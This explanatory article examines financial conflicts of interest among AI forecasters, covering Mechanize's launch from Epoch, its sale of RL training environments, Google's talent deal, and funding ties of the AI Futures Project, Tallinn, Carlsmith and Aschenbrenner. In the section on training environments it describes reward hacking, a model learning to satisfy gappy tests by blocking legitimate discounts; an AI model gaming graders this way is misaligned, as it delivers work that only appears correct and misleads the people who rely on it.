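Besiroglu announced Mechanize on X on 17 April 2025. His co-founders were Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both Epoch researchers. The company's goal was "the full automation of all work", according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025), which retells a TechCrunch report. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in San Francisco that the company hoped to make a fully automated economy happen "as fast as possible".

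Barnett had left Epoch before the launch. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune that Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". During those weeks, Epoch's associate director and one of its researchers were preparing to sell products to the labs whose models Epoch tested. This was a conflict of interest even if neither of them worked on anything it could have affected.

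The founders estimated the size of the market by adding up wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. The company called this potential "absurdly large". The totals are a poor guide to what Mechanize could earn, because they measure what employers now spend on labour. If AI did a job for a tenth of the wage and several companies offered it, most of the saving would go to employers and their customers. Much of the rest would go to the labs and chip owners. A company that supplies the labs with training material would get a small part of what remained.

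In its launch announcement, Mechanize bet that most of the value of AI would come from automating ordinary jobs, whereas some people in the labs expect the largest gains from AI scientists, a "country of geniuses" working in a data centre. Mechanize planned to begin with office work, since manual work would also need robots.

Three of the four anchor investors in Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, also backed Mechanize. They are Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Patrick Collison. Other backers include Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Besiroglu and Erdil on his podcast that same month, and Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, the kind of lab that buys training environments. Another investor, Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a cryptocurrency hedge fund and calls himself an effective altruist, told TechCrunch that the founders had "thought deeper on AI than anyone I know".

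Arab Times also lists Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of Google's AI division, as a backer. The investor list now on Mechanize's website does not include him.

### How a training environment works

The simulated task in a training environment might be to fix an online shop that gives customers their discount twice if they go back from the payment page.

The seller first builds an isolated copy of the workplace. It contains the shop's source code, a database of invented orders, and the tools a programmer would use to search files, edit them and run the program. The seller also includes an instruction, perhaps written as a short complaint from a colleague. Finally, the seller writes a grader, which in this case could be 30 automatic tests hidden from the model. Five fail until the bug is fixed, and the other 25 check that refunds, payments and ordinary discounts still work.

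An AI lab that buys the environment has its model attempt the repair many times, always from the same starting point. The model reads files, tries out the shop, changes some code and reports that it has finished. The attempts differ because the model's words and actions are partly random. One attempt might add a check at the payment page, while another might remove the discount.

After each attempt, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if all 30 pass and 0 if any fail. If the model makes 64 attempts and 8 succeed, the average reward is 8/64, or 0.125. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training program subtracts this average from each reward, so a successful attempt scores 0.875 and a failed one −0.125.

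The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If r is the reward of one attempt, m the average reward and p the probability that the model assigns to the actions it took, the change in the weights is proportional to:

(r − m) × ∇ log p, added up over all attempts

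The symbol ∇ stands for the direction that the weights must move in to make those actions more likely. Labs use more elaborate rules based on the same principle.

No one ever shows the model the right repair. The training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common, such as reproducing the fault before editing anything, or checking where else in the program the discount is calculated. Those habits are also useful in other programs, so practice on an invented shop can improve a model's work on real software. A model learns little from a single task, so labs train it on large collections of tasks.

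This scoring method is also why the labs have to keep buying tasks. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 64 succeed. A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds at it, and each improvement in the model makes some old tasks useless. Mechanize therefore has to keep making harder ones.

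The grader is often the hardest part to get right, because the training rewards whatever passes. A model that blocks any second discount, even a legitimate one, would pass all 30 tests if none of them covered a customer with two valid vouchers. If many tasks had such gaps, the model would learn to satisfy tests instead of doing the job. Mechanize has a commercial reason to stress quality, and one of its essays is titled *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*.

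### Why selling environments advances AI

A benchmark such as FrontierMath, much like a training environment, consists of a set of problems and a way to mark the answers. Epoch uses the benchmark to measure a model without changing it, whereas a lab uses the scores from an environment to train the model. Epoch's reports may speed up or slow down AI development, depending on what readers do with them, but labs buy environments only to make their models more capable.

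It is harder to judge how much Mechanize has sped up AI. The company says it sells to "the leading AI labs" but does not name them, and it trains no models itself. Labs can also write their own environments or buy them from other startups, so Mechanize speeds up AI only if it supplies something they could not have got elsewhere at about the same time. Critics who treated the launch as an important acceleration assumed that the company would succeed, which few startups with such large ambitions do.

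Mechanize's product is also still far from the company's stated aim. In the launch announcement, the founders promised environments for long tasks without clear criteria for success, including coordinating with other people and changing priorities when something goes wrong. Nobody can write a few dozen tests that settle whether a manager handled a dispute between colleagues well. A year after the launch, the company still described its focus as software engineering, where work is unusually easy to grade because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

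### How critics and Epoch responded

Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, replied on X within days. He expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch. He agreed that automating most human labour would be an enormous prize for companies, but thought it would be "a huge loss for most humans". Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

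Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise in an automated economy because people would be more valuable in complementary roles that AI could not fill. This is hard to reconcile with the company's goal of automating all work, which would leave no such roles. He also pointed out that people have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. Someone who owns no property or shares would have to rely on the government to tax the owners of AI and pass the money on.

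Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, was more concerned about Epoch. He called the launch "approximate confirmation" that its research had been feeding directly into work on frontier AI capabilities. The launch is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that people with Epoch's skills and knowledge could build a product for the labs, not that any particular Epoch study had helped a lab train a model. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which Epoch had disclosed only a few months earlier, was a better reason for suspicion. Others complained that the founders had damaged the trust that a neutral institute depends on.

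Epoch publicly wished Mechanize's founders luck, though one of its directors joked on X that a "comms crisis" was what they had wanted for their birthday. Sevilla said that he personally favoured faster AI development, but that he was staying at Epoch and that his staff held a range of views.

Sevilla gave a fuller answer in June, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). He wrote that Epoch as an organization was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that it made no policy recommendations. It would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down if their main purpose was to inform the public. He rejected the idea that Epoch was an incubator for companies. He noted that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, a nearly opposite direction to Mechanize's.

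Sevilla said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for Mechanize, one more person than the three founders in press reports. He also said that when staff wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch, the institute might negotiate a deal with them at a fair price. Habryka had raised this question about Epoch's benchmarks, but Sevilla did not say whether Mechanize had made such a deal.

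Epoch has since published the questions it asks before accepting a partner, including whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements with industry over access to data. These rules protect a report from the influence of the client who commissioned it, but they do little about the conflict of interest when an employee is planning a company that will sell to the same client.

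Epoch's main donor, at least, seems to have been satisfied. Epoch lists an $8.5 million grant from the foundation in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. In 2026 the foundation, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave another $26 million, nearly twice what it had given in all the years before the launch. The largest grant, $22.7 million, came in October 2026 and brought the total to about $47.8 million. The foundation may still have disliked Mechanize, but it kept paying for Epoch's data after the departures.

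### The $500 million valuation

In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* names the investors as Marco Mascorro, the AI researcher Devendra Chaplot, and Adam D'Angelo, who founded the website Quora and has sat on OpenAI's board. The round valued the company at $500 million, including the money raised.

The new investors therefore bought about 1.8% of the company. Because only a few people bought such a small share, the price they paid only roughly indicates what the whole company would sell for. Still, the valuation made the founders rich on paper a year after they announced the company. It was less than a thousandth of 1% of the $60 trillion in wages that they had used to describe their market.

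### Google's talks and what came of them

On 5 August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating with Mechanize, citing four people familiar with the discussions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), Google would pay about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology and would hire some of its staff. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, put the sum at more than $1.5 billion and the company's size at about 35 people. The payment would be over $40 million per employee and three times the company's April valuation.

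Google wanted help with programming, where customers generally preferred Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to its own agents. It had made a similar deal with the coding startup Windsurf. A large company can get most of what it wants from a startup by licensing its technology and hiring the people who made it, without the antitrust review that a formal takeover may bring.

If Jeff Dean, Google's most senior AI scientist, still held the stake that the press had reported in 2025, he had a personal financial interest in a company that his employer was trying to pay. There is no indication that he took part in the negotiations. On the day the talks became public, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean was leaving to start his own company.

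On 25 August Gonzales (2026), in *Google's $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight*, still wrote that Google "may be considering" a deal with Mechanize. In September Business Insider reported that Google had completed it, as a hiring deal. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved with him. They work mainly on "mid-training", a stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its final tuning. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi.

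The price remains unknown. IT之家 describes the financial terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion that Google discussed in the earlier talks, and the actual payment may have been quite different.

| Point | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in April 2026 | $500 million, including $9.1 million of new money | Company announcement, via Distill Intelligence |
| Sum discussed with Google | About $1.5 billion or more | Four unnamed people, via SiliconANGLE and Dina |
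| Sum Google paid | No confirmed figure | |
| Licence to the technology | Non-exclusive in the August talks, final terms unconfirmed | SiliconANGLE |
| Besiroglu's move to Google DeepMind | Since August 2026 | His LinkedIn profile, via IT之家 |
| Other staff who moved | More than ten engineers | Press reports, via IT之家 |
| Chief executive of Mechanize | Guive Assadi | IT之家 |

IT之家 also writes that Mechanize has lost its founding team, but it names only Besiroglu among those who went to Google. It is less clear where Erdil and Barnett now work, or what any of the founders received. In such deals, the buyer may pay the company a licence fee, which the company can distribute to its shareholders, and offer separate pay packages to the people it hires. A founder who moves to the buyer can gain from both, while an investor such as Patel gains only from the fee.

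Before the move, Besiroglu had a founder's stake in a company that sold to several labs. He now works for one of them, and Epoch, the institute he co-founded, is supposed to judge his employer's models impartially. Epoch still works with Google DeepMind, and in 2026 it used FrontierMath to evaluate the lab's "AI co-mathematician".

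## Forecasting groups whose staff or funders own AI shares

Aschenbrenner and the founders of Mechanize hold their stakes themselves. At other forecasting groups, the AI shares belong to a donor or to a nonprofit that a staff member helps run. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has both kinds of connection. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for risking most of his wealth so he could keep criticizing OpenAI.

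### The AI Futures Project and Macroscopic Ventures

In early 2026 Jonas Vollmer was chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, in charge of communications and operations. The project disclosed on its team page that "he also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation". The page did not mention Anthropic, so readers had to look elsewhere, for example on the EA Forum, to learn that Macroscopic's investments included it.

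Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In July 2022, when it was called Polaris Ventures, it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum's entry *Polaris Ventures*. It was one of several investors in Anthropic's first funding round, the $124 million Series A, and in the $580 million Series B, which the forum's Anthropic entry says Sam Bankman-Fried led. The forum does not give the size of Macroscopic's share. It lists Anthropic under "past investments", but does not make clear whether Macroscopic has sold.

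Macroscopic says on its profile on the jobs site Idealist that it makes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined, and that it expects to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead". It doesn't say where the extra money will come from. Anthropic shares would be an obvious source if Macroscopic still owns them.

The project disclosed less when it asked the public for money in 2025. In *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, Vollmer told potential donors that he had spent 11 years founding and leading AI safety nonprofits. He did not mention Macroscopic, though he may not have had his role there yet. The appeal also cited praise for *AI 2027* from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

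The people a disclosure matters to can easily miss it if it is on a team page. By the time of the appeal, the project had run about 35 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting as the US president, China or the head of the leading AI company. It planned several for senior officials in Washington. An official who takes part may never look up who runs the organization behind the exercise.

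Kokotajlo and his fellow researchers, rather than Vollmer, set the project's dates, so Macroscopic's investment is unlikely to affect them. Any influence would more plausibly be on communications, such as which findings the project promotes and to whom. There is no sign that this has happened, and the project's recommendation to delay superintelligence until 2040 would probably hurt Anthropic's share price if governments adopted it.

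### When the gain goes to grants

Macroscopic's staff cannot personally keep gains from its investments. A nonprofit's manager is also free from the pressure that Aschenbrenner faced in July 2026.

The manager would still have $100 million more to give away, and people who choose this work usually care a lot about where the money goes. Macroscopic funds research on cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare, and ways to keep dangerous people from misusing AI. Its past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Vollmer co-founded. A bigger budget also brings more staff, more influence, and more applicants who want to stay on good terms with the funder.

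For someone who would have donated a personal profit anyway, it makes little difference whether the shares belong to them or to a foundation they help to run. An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity made a similar point in a comment on a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The employee conceded that donations that depended on Anthropic's success were still "a source of bias", but thought their own shares added very little to it. Because colleagues with similar priorities owned far more equity, the employee already had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want the company to succeed.

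Someone who wants grant money to reduce the risk of catastrophe has no reason to want it if getting it would cause a larger catastrophe, whereas personal wealth benefits its owner even if others are harmed. But this restrains charitable investors only if they honestly weigh the good their grants do against the harm their investments do. A grantmaker can easily overrate the good that next year's grants will do and underrate the harm done by the company that pays for them.

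### Jaan Tallinn's investments and grants

Jaan Tallinn invested early in AI labs and is one of the main funders of the people who forecast what those labs will do. He made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009, and by 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups (Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023). He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He also led Anthropic's Series A and invested in its Series B.

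Tallinn had believed since 2009 that AI could threaten humanity. He invested to "displace money that doesn't care", so that AI companies would have owners who worried about safety. He had doubts about Anthropic from the start, because another competitor could speed up the AI race. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, and didn't take one himself.

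By April 2023 Tallinn thought the plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and other labs he had funded had not signed it. Clark replied that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, which would have restricted companies he partly owned.

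Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as the funder of every grant in that year's round but does not list his investments. The AI Futures Project received $2,035,000, the largest sum on the published list and about 6% of the $34.3 million total.

Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good every additional dollar would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates after discussing them. Tallinn then specified how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator, and software used these numbers to calculate proposed grants. This process makes it harder for any one person's preferences, including Tallinn's, to decide a grant, but he still made the final decision and could adjust the amounts.

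As part of the project's grant, Tallinn promised to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $500,000, until the end of June 2026. One stated goal of such pledges was to make recipients more independent, so the fund evidently saw reliance on a single donor as a weakness. Another $95,000 of the grant was an advance that the project had received earlier. The remaining $1.44 million is the figure Vollmer gave when he announced the grant in September 2025.

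In the same update, he reported another $3.05 million from private donors, about twice the fund's cash grant. He did not name the donors, so people outside the project can't allow for any AI shares they own, as they can for Tallinn's history with Anthropic.

Tallinn also funds many of the organizations that a reader might use to check the project's forecasts. In the same round, he supported METR, whose measurements Kokotajlo uses in his timelines, with up to $548,000, most of it in matching funds. The forecasting site Metaculus received $750,000, and Sage Future, a nonprofit co-founded by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, received $170,000. Tallinn has also donated to Epoch. These donations don't suggest that he tells the organizations what to find, but if a fall in AI shares shrank his fortune, several of them could lose income at once.

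### Refusing OpenAI's exit terms

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned through their time at the company.

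Kokotajlo refused. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to lose all of it, according to a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald republished in June 2024. TIME put the equity's value at about $2 million.

After Piper's report caused an uproar, OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company was releasing most of them from the agreements. In a statement to CNBC, relayed by Quartz, OpenAI said it had never taken vested equity from people who did not sign. Kokotajlo confirmed that month that he still had his equity, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a copy of his Wikipedia article.

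Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests. The company still offered him the equity, which he valued at "close to a million dollars", if he signed, but he refused. OpenAI's later assurance applied only to vested units, so it did not entitle him to the equity he had turned down.

| | Daniel Kokotajlo | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
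|---|---|---|
| Departure from OpenAI | Resigned in April 2024 | Fired in April 2024 |
| Equity at stake | About $1.7 million (NZ Herald) or $2 million (TIME) | Close to $1 million (Patel) |
| Had it vested? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Kept it | Gave up the offer, and OpenAI's later assurance did not cover it |

Kokotajlo risked a fortune, though people often describe him as having given one up. The difference hardly matters for judging his character, since he expected to lose the money when he made the decision, but it is more relevant to his present interests. In May 2024 he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had made up most of his wealth. His biography on the AI Futures Project's team page mentions his old job but not the equity, so readers cannot tell from it whether he has since sold the stake, given it away or kept it.

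Kokotajlo's refusal has helped the project raise money. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who donated $5,000, cited his reputation as a whistleblower "who tried to walk away from large amounts of money" as one reason the group might get policymakers' attention. The refusal is good evidence that Kokotajlo would give up a lot of money to speak freely. Aschenbrenner made a similar choice, and within months he was running a hedge fund whose fees could far exceed the sum he had turned down. Refusing money once is weak evidence of how a later and much larger stake might affect someone's judgement.

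### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith moved from a foundation that funded AI forecasting to a company that builds AI. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and eventually led the team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team's work included Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on timelines and Carlsmith's own estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

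He joined Anthropic because he believed that it did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and that he could do useful work there. He put the probability that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

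Carlsmith settled in advance what he could publish. Anthropic would have to approve anything about his work for the company, but he could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He planned to keep the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some pressure, because colleagues' opinions can discourage criticism even without a rule against it. If he could no longer write what he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

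Carlsmith acknowledged that money posed "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". He intended to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic or see its equity lose its value. He also disclosed that he already owned shares in several listed companies whose prices tend to move with AI, so, like many researchers, he had a financial stake in the industry before he joined a lab. In a footnote, he explained that equity in an employer is more troubling than such shares because an employee with influence over safety decisions can directly affect its value.

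One commenter asked why Carlsmith was taking equity when his job might require him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that he took the conflict seriously but would accept the equity for now, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest. He could donate some of it, and he also gave weight to his own security, his freedom to choose future work, and the possibility of raising children. He said he would keep reconsidering as his influence at the company changed, and would give up the equity if he decided he should.

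## The case that a stake compromises the forecaster

Carlsmith conceded that equity might distort his incentives, but accepted the equity anyway. Critics think forecasters with stakes in AI underestimate this distortion, and that it would be a problem even if every forecaster were honest. Much of this criticism comes from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Many of the critics share the forecasters' belief that AGI may come soon.

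### Who gains when AI moves faster

While Aschenbrenner was still setting up his fund, Chana Messinger posted a note on the Effective Altruism Forum explaining why the plan was worrying. Aschenbrenner and his investors would profit from faster progress towards AGI, so they would have a reason to encourage it even if that made AI less safe. Messinger added that investors such as Patrick Collison seemed to care more about economic and technological development than about the risks of AI, so they were unlikely to push the fund towards caution.

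Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies test each new model for six months before release. If investors expect the rule to reduce spending on data centres, a fund that owns data-centre shares loses money immediately. Any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe benefits the fund's manager only as much as everyone else. A purely self-interested manager would therefore oppose some delays that are good for the public.

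Nobody collects returns on a portfolio after human extinction, so an investor who considers only the money can ignore futures in which it happens. The prospect of suffering in a catastrophe therefore corrects the manager's incentive less than one might expect.

One reader replied to Messinger that the fund would not necessarily speed anything up, since even a large purchase of shares in a company like Google has little effect on it. The reader made an exception for venture capital that helped launch the next Anthropic. The fund has since moved closer to that kind of investing, notably by putting $500 million into the chip-making startup Source Foundry. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI.

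Messinger expected the essay's influence on governments to matter more than the fund's money, and other critics have focused on that influence. In *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026), an Austrian magazine profile, critics from the AI safety community accuse Aschenbrenner of stoking national security fears and profiting from them. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people who agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments still disapproved of encouraging a race with China, or of using excitement about AGI to raise money, "even if the hype is justified".

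However, Aschenbrenner's policy views do not suit every AI investor. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development, and he told Patel that his firm would have to "get it right on nationalization". A takeover could be ruinous for an AI lab's shareholders, but a government project would still need chips and electricity, and the fund's first disclosed holdings were mostly in electricity and equipment. Critics therefore need to know what a forecaster owns before they can say which advice is self-serving.

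In a discussion that Jeffrey Caruso started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter had no objection to AI safety researchers investing their own savings in Nvidia. The commenter thought Aschenbrenner's case was different because he was investing other people's money, and most of the gains would go to them. Those investors have not promised to spend the money on safety, which weakens any defence of the fund as mission hedging (investing in assets that gain value in the futures where one's cause most needs money).

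Managing other people's money can also encourage risk, because a manager usually takes a share of clients' profits but does not repay their losses. Aschenbrenner had almost all of his own wealth in the fund, which reduces this problem. But he told Patel that a friend had jokingly called the firm a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came this decade, his investments would gain value as his intelligence lost it. If it didn't, the firm would do badly, but he would still be clever and in his twenties. An older client could not count on having as much time to recover from the losses.

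### Being believed before being right

A forecaster can also gain from persuading people, whether or not the forecast comes true. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of AI shares and its manager publishes an essay predicting AGI by 2030. If the essay persuades readers to buy and the shares rise by 2%, the fund gains $20 million years before anyone can check the prediction.

If a fund's $1 billion position rises 2%, the fund gains $20 million. A manager who takes 20% of profits would receive $4 million of that, provided the gain lasts until the fund calculates its fees. If the fund had borrowed three quarters of the $1 billion, the 2% rise would be an 8% return on its own capital.

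Now suppose someone owns the same shares but cannot sell them for three years, and it becomes clear during that time whether the forecast was right. If it was, the shares end up 30% higher, and if it was wrong, they return to their original price.

| | Fund that sells just after the essay | Holder who must wait three years |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast proves right | Gains $20 million | Gains $300 million |
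| Forecast proves wrong | Gains $20 million | Gains nothing |

The essay makes no difference to the second holder. If the forecast was right, the price would have risen anyway as the evidence came in, and if it was wrong, the early rise has disappeared by the time they sell. This holder profits only if the forecast is true, while the fund can profit as long as other people believe it until the fund sells.

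A forecaster who has to wait to profit can still have an incentive to persuade, because belief in a forecast can change what happens. One critic compared Aschenbrenner to a seller of maps. If his map shows a town where there is none, and enough merchants and customers travel there, a town will appear. Talk of a race to AGI could similarly bring about the predicted spending. A startup founder can also use a forecast to raise money and hire long before selling any shares.

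A real case from May 2026 resembles the worked example, though it began with a regulatory filing rather than an essay. Nishant (2026) reported for Reuters that shares in Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 6.4% after Situational Awareness disclosed a $2.6 billion stake. The fund gained about $166 million on paper in a day. It could hardly have cashed in the whole gain, because it was now Nebius's largest shareholder and selling quickly would have pushed the price down. The law required the disclosure, and other news may have contributed to the rise, but the reaction suggests that many investors were willing to buy because Aschenbrenner had.

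The original essay fits the pattern less well. The fund took its first money about five months after the essay came out, so it probably had no shares to sell then, and a fund that is about to buy benefits from low prices. The essay did help Aschenbrenner find clients. He was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on its thesis, according to a critique on the law and security site Lawfare. Goldman describes the essay and the fund as reinforcing each other, because the essay gives a book-length argument for the investment and the fund shows that its author is willing to bet on it.

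Aschenbrenner has also explained why his trade depended on changing people's minds. When Patel asked why markets had not already priced in AGI, Aschenbrenner answered that the idea had not yet spread through society. Earlier in the interview, he said that much more of society needed to "wake up" to AGI for national security. If he was right on both points, publishing the essay served the public and would eventually raise the value of his investments.

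This is also the best defence of a forecaster who buys and then publishes. Someone who sincerely thinks investors are wrong about AI will naturally do both, and if the forecast is correct, readers benefit from hearing it early. A sincere forecaster and a cynical one behave the same way until the price rises. After that, the sincere one has a reason to wait for the $300 million, while the cynical one has a reason to sell and take the $20 million. To tell them apart, outsiders would have to watch for sales, which appear in filings weeks later or not at all. Even a sale may have an innocent explanation, such as a margin call.

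### What a forecaster leaves out

Another reply to Messinger's note predicted that the fund's publications would become less reliable because they would draw on the same insights as its trades. The author expected this to happen mainly through omission. For example, the fund might leave out important details or say too little about promising technologies it had been unable to invest in.

A fund has two reasons to keep quiet. The first is to protect a trade it has not finished making. The Energy Mag's *Nebius Jumps as AI Hedge Fund Situational Awareness Reveals 5.6% Stake* (2026) points out that Situational Awareness's stake in Nebius did not appear in its filing for the end of March. The fund therefore seems to have bought the stake during April and May. If other traders had learned of the plan and raised the price by 6.4% beforehand, the fund would have paid well over $100 million more for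 the same shares. Investors expect a manager to keep such plans secret, so a manager who is also a public forecaster has to hide some of their most useful beliefs, such as which company they think will benefit most from the next year of AI progress.

A fund manager may also withhold research to avoid weakening a position the fund already holds. If the fund's analysts find evidence that data-centre companies are building more than their customers need, the manager can sell first and publish later, or never publish. Readers would then keep relying on an old forecast that its author wrote sincerely but no longer fully believes.

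There is no public evidence that Aschenbrenner has done this. The nearest thing is a letter he sent to clients on 24 July 2026, days before the sale to Citadel. According to The Decoder, he reported the fund's 439% gain for the first half of the year while asking for new money. Funds normally report half-year returns in July, and he mentioned the recent fall, but a true figure can give the wrong impression when the period it covers has just ended.

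Forecasters without investments leave things out too. Aschenbrenner argued that people at AI labs cannot speak freely, and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI supports him. A fund manager can criticize OpenAI without losing a job there, but is probably least free to speak about the companies the fund owns. Readers who want to learn what each group leaves out would do better to follow several forecasters with different employers and investments than to look for one with no ties.

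### How optimists come to hold the stakes

Critics can argue that a stake biases forecasters without accusing anyone of dishonesty. A commenter on a post about Mechanize by Chris Leong argued that people who are optimistic about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is too dangerous to speed up may have to leave a company like Mechanize, while a colleague who becomes more enthusiastic can stay. Even among honest people with good intentions, the commenter wrote, "the disparity in returns to optimism is epistemically toxic".

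Forecasters with a stake could come to favour the convenient view through motivated reasoning, as they gradually drift towards it, or through selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. For example, half of a group of 100 forecasters might think that faster AI progress would be good for the world. If AI companies and funds recruit 20 of these optimists and 5 of the others, 80% of the 25 people with a stake will be optimists, compared with 40% of the 75 without one. Money changed no one's opinion in this example, though a reader might take the gap as proof that it had corrupted the first group. The public would still get a distorted picture if the 25 had most of the money and attention.

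Selection can explain much of Aschenbrenner's career. Caruso also asked on LessWrong what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns about safety. In the replies to *jeffreycaruso's Shortform* (2024), a user called mesaoptimizer answered that Aschenbrenner had always expected the safety problem to be solvable, and about as hard as making AI more capable. This optimism made him well suited to running an investment firm, because it persuaded investors to give him money. An equally able researcher who expected AI to kill everyone would have had much more trouble raising $225 million.

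Motivated reasoning is harder to establish. One person who replied to Messinger believed that people who are intelligent enough can convince themselves that almost anything is good, so a clever justification for starting an AGI hedge fund is very weak evidence that it is a good idea. A commenter in Caruso's discussion noted that Aschenbrenner's beliefs about AI happened to be the kind that would give him more power. Both remarks are reasons for suspicion, but they would apply equally to someone whose profitable beliefs were correct.

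Aschenbrenner warned Patel that people who state a position in public may cling to it despite contrary evidence. He was talking about reputation, but a financial stake in the position gives them another reason not to change their minds.

The founders of Mechanize faced similar suspicions. After Leong criticized the company for concentrating on automating software engineering, co-founder Matthew Barnett defended it in the replies. Barnett thought AI that could write software was unlikely to set off a runaway loop of self-improvement, so he saw programming mainly as a large and growing part of office work. He also thought speeding up AI was probably good in any case, because people alive today would get medical and economic benefits sooner, and he did not expect long-term harms large enough to outweigh them.

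Another participant asked why the founders had not stayed at Epoch and waited to see whether AI progress stalled, and someone suggested that they did not want to miss the boom. One commenter wrote that money can stop people from considering obvious alternatives while they sincerely believe they acted for other reasons, but admitted having no way of knowing whether this had happened at Mechanize.

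Barnett wrote that he "continued" to hold these views and had already explained them at length elsewhere, which suggests that he was an optimist before he became a founder. The founders' timelines don't look like simple salesmanship either. According to a commenter on Leong's post, one of them had recently put AGI 30 to 40 years away, and two argued for later dates than Patel, who had invested in the company. But a long and steady path to AGI would also suit a company that sells training environments, so money could still have influenced the forecast.

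### Trust in a forecasting institute

Leong's original post, written soon after Mechanize launched, was about what the company's founders had done to Epoch and to people who cooperated with it. Leong argued that a forecasting institute benefits from hiring people who disagree about AI, because they correct each other's biases, and from outsiders being able to share information without worrying about what the staff will do with it. In Leong's view, such hiring and sharing both become harder if employees who are less worried about AI use what they have learned to "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way".

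Leong described the launch as "a massive burning of the commons", meaning that a few people had used up trust that a whole community relied on. A safety researcher who can't tell which of an institute's employees might later start an AI company may tell none of them anything. The institute's other employees then lose a source through no fault of their own.

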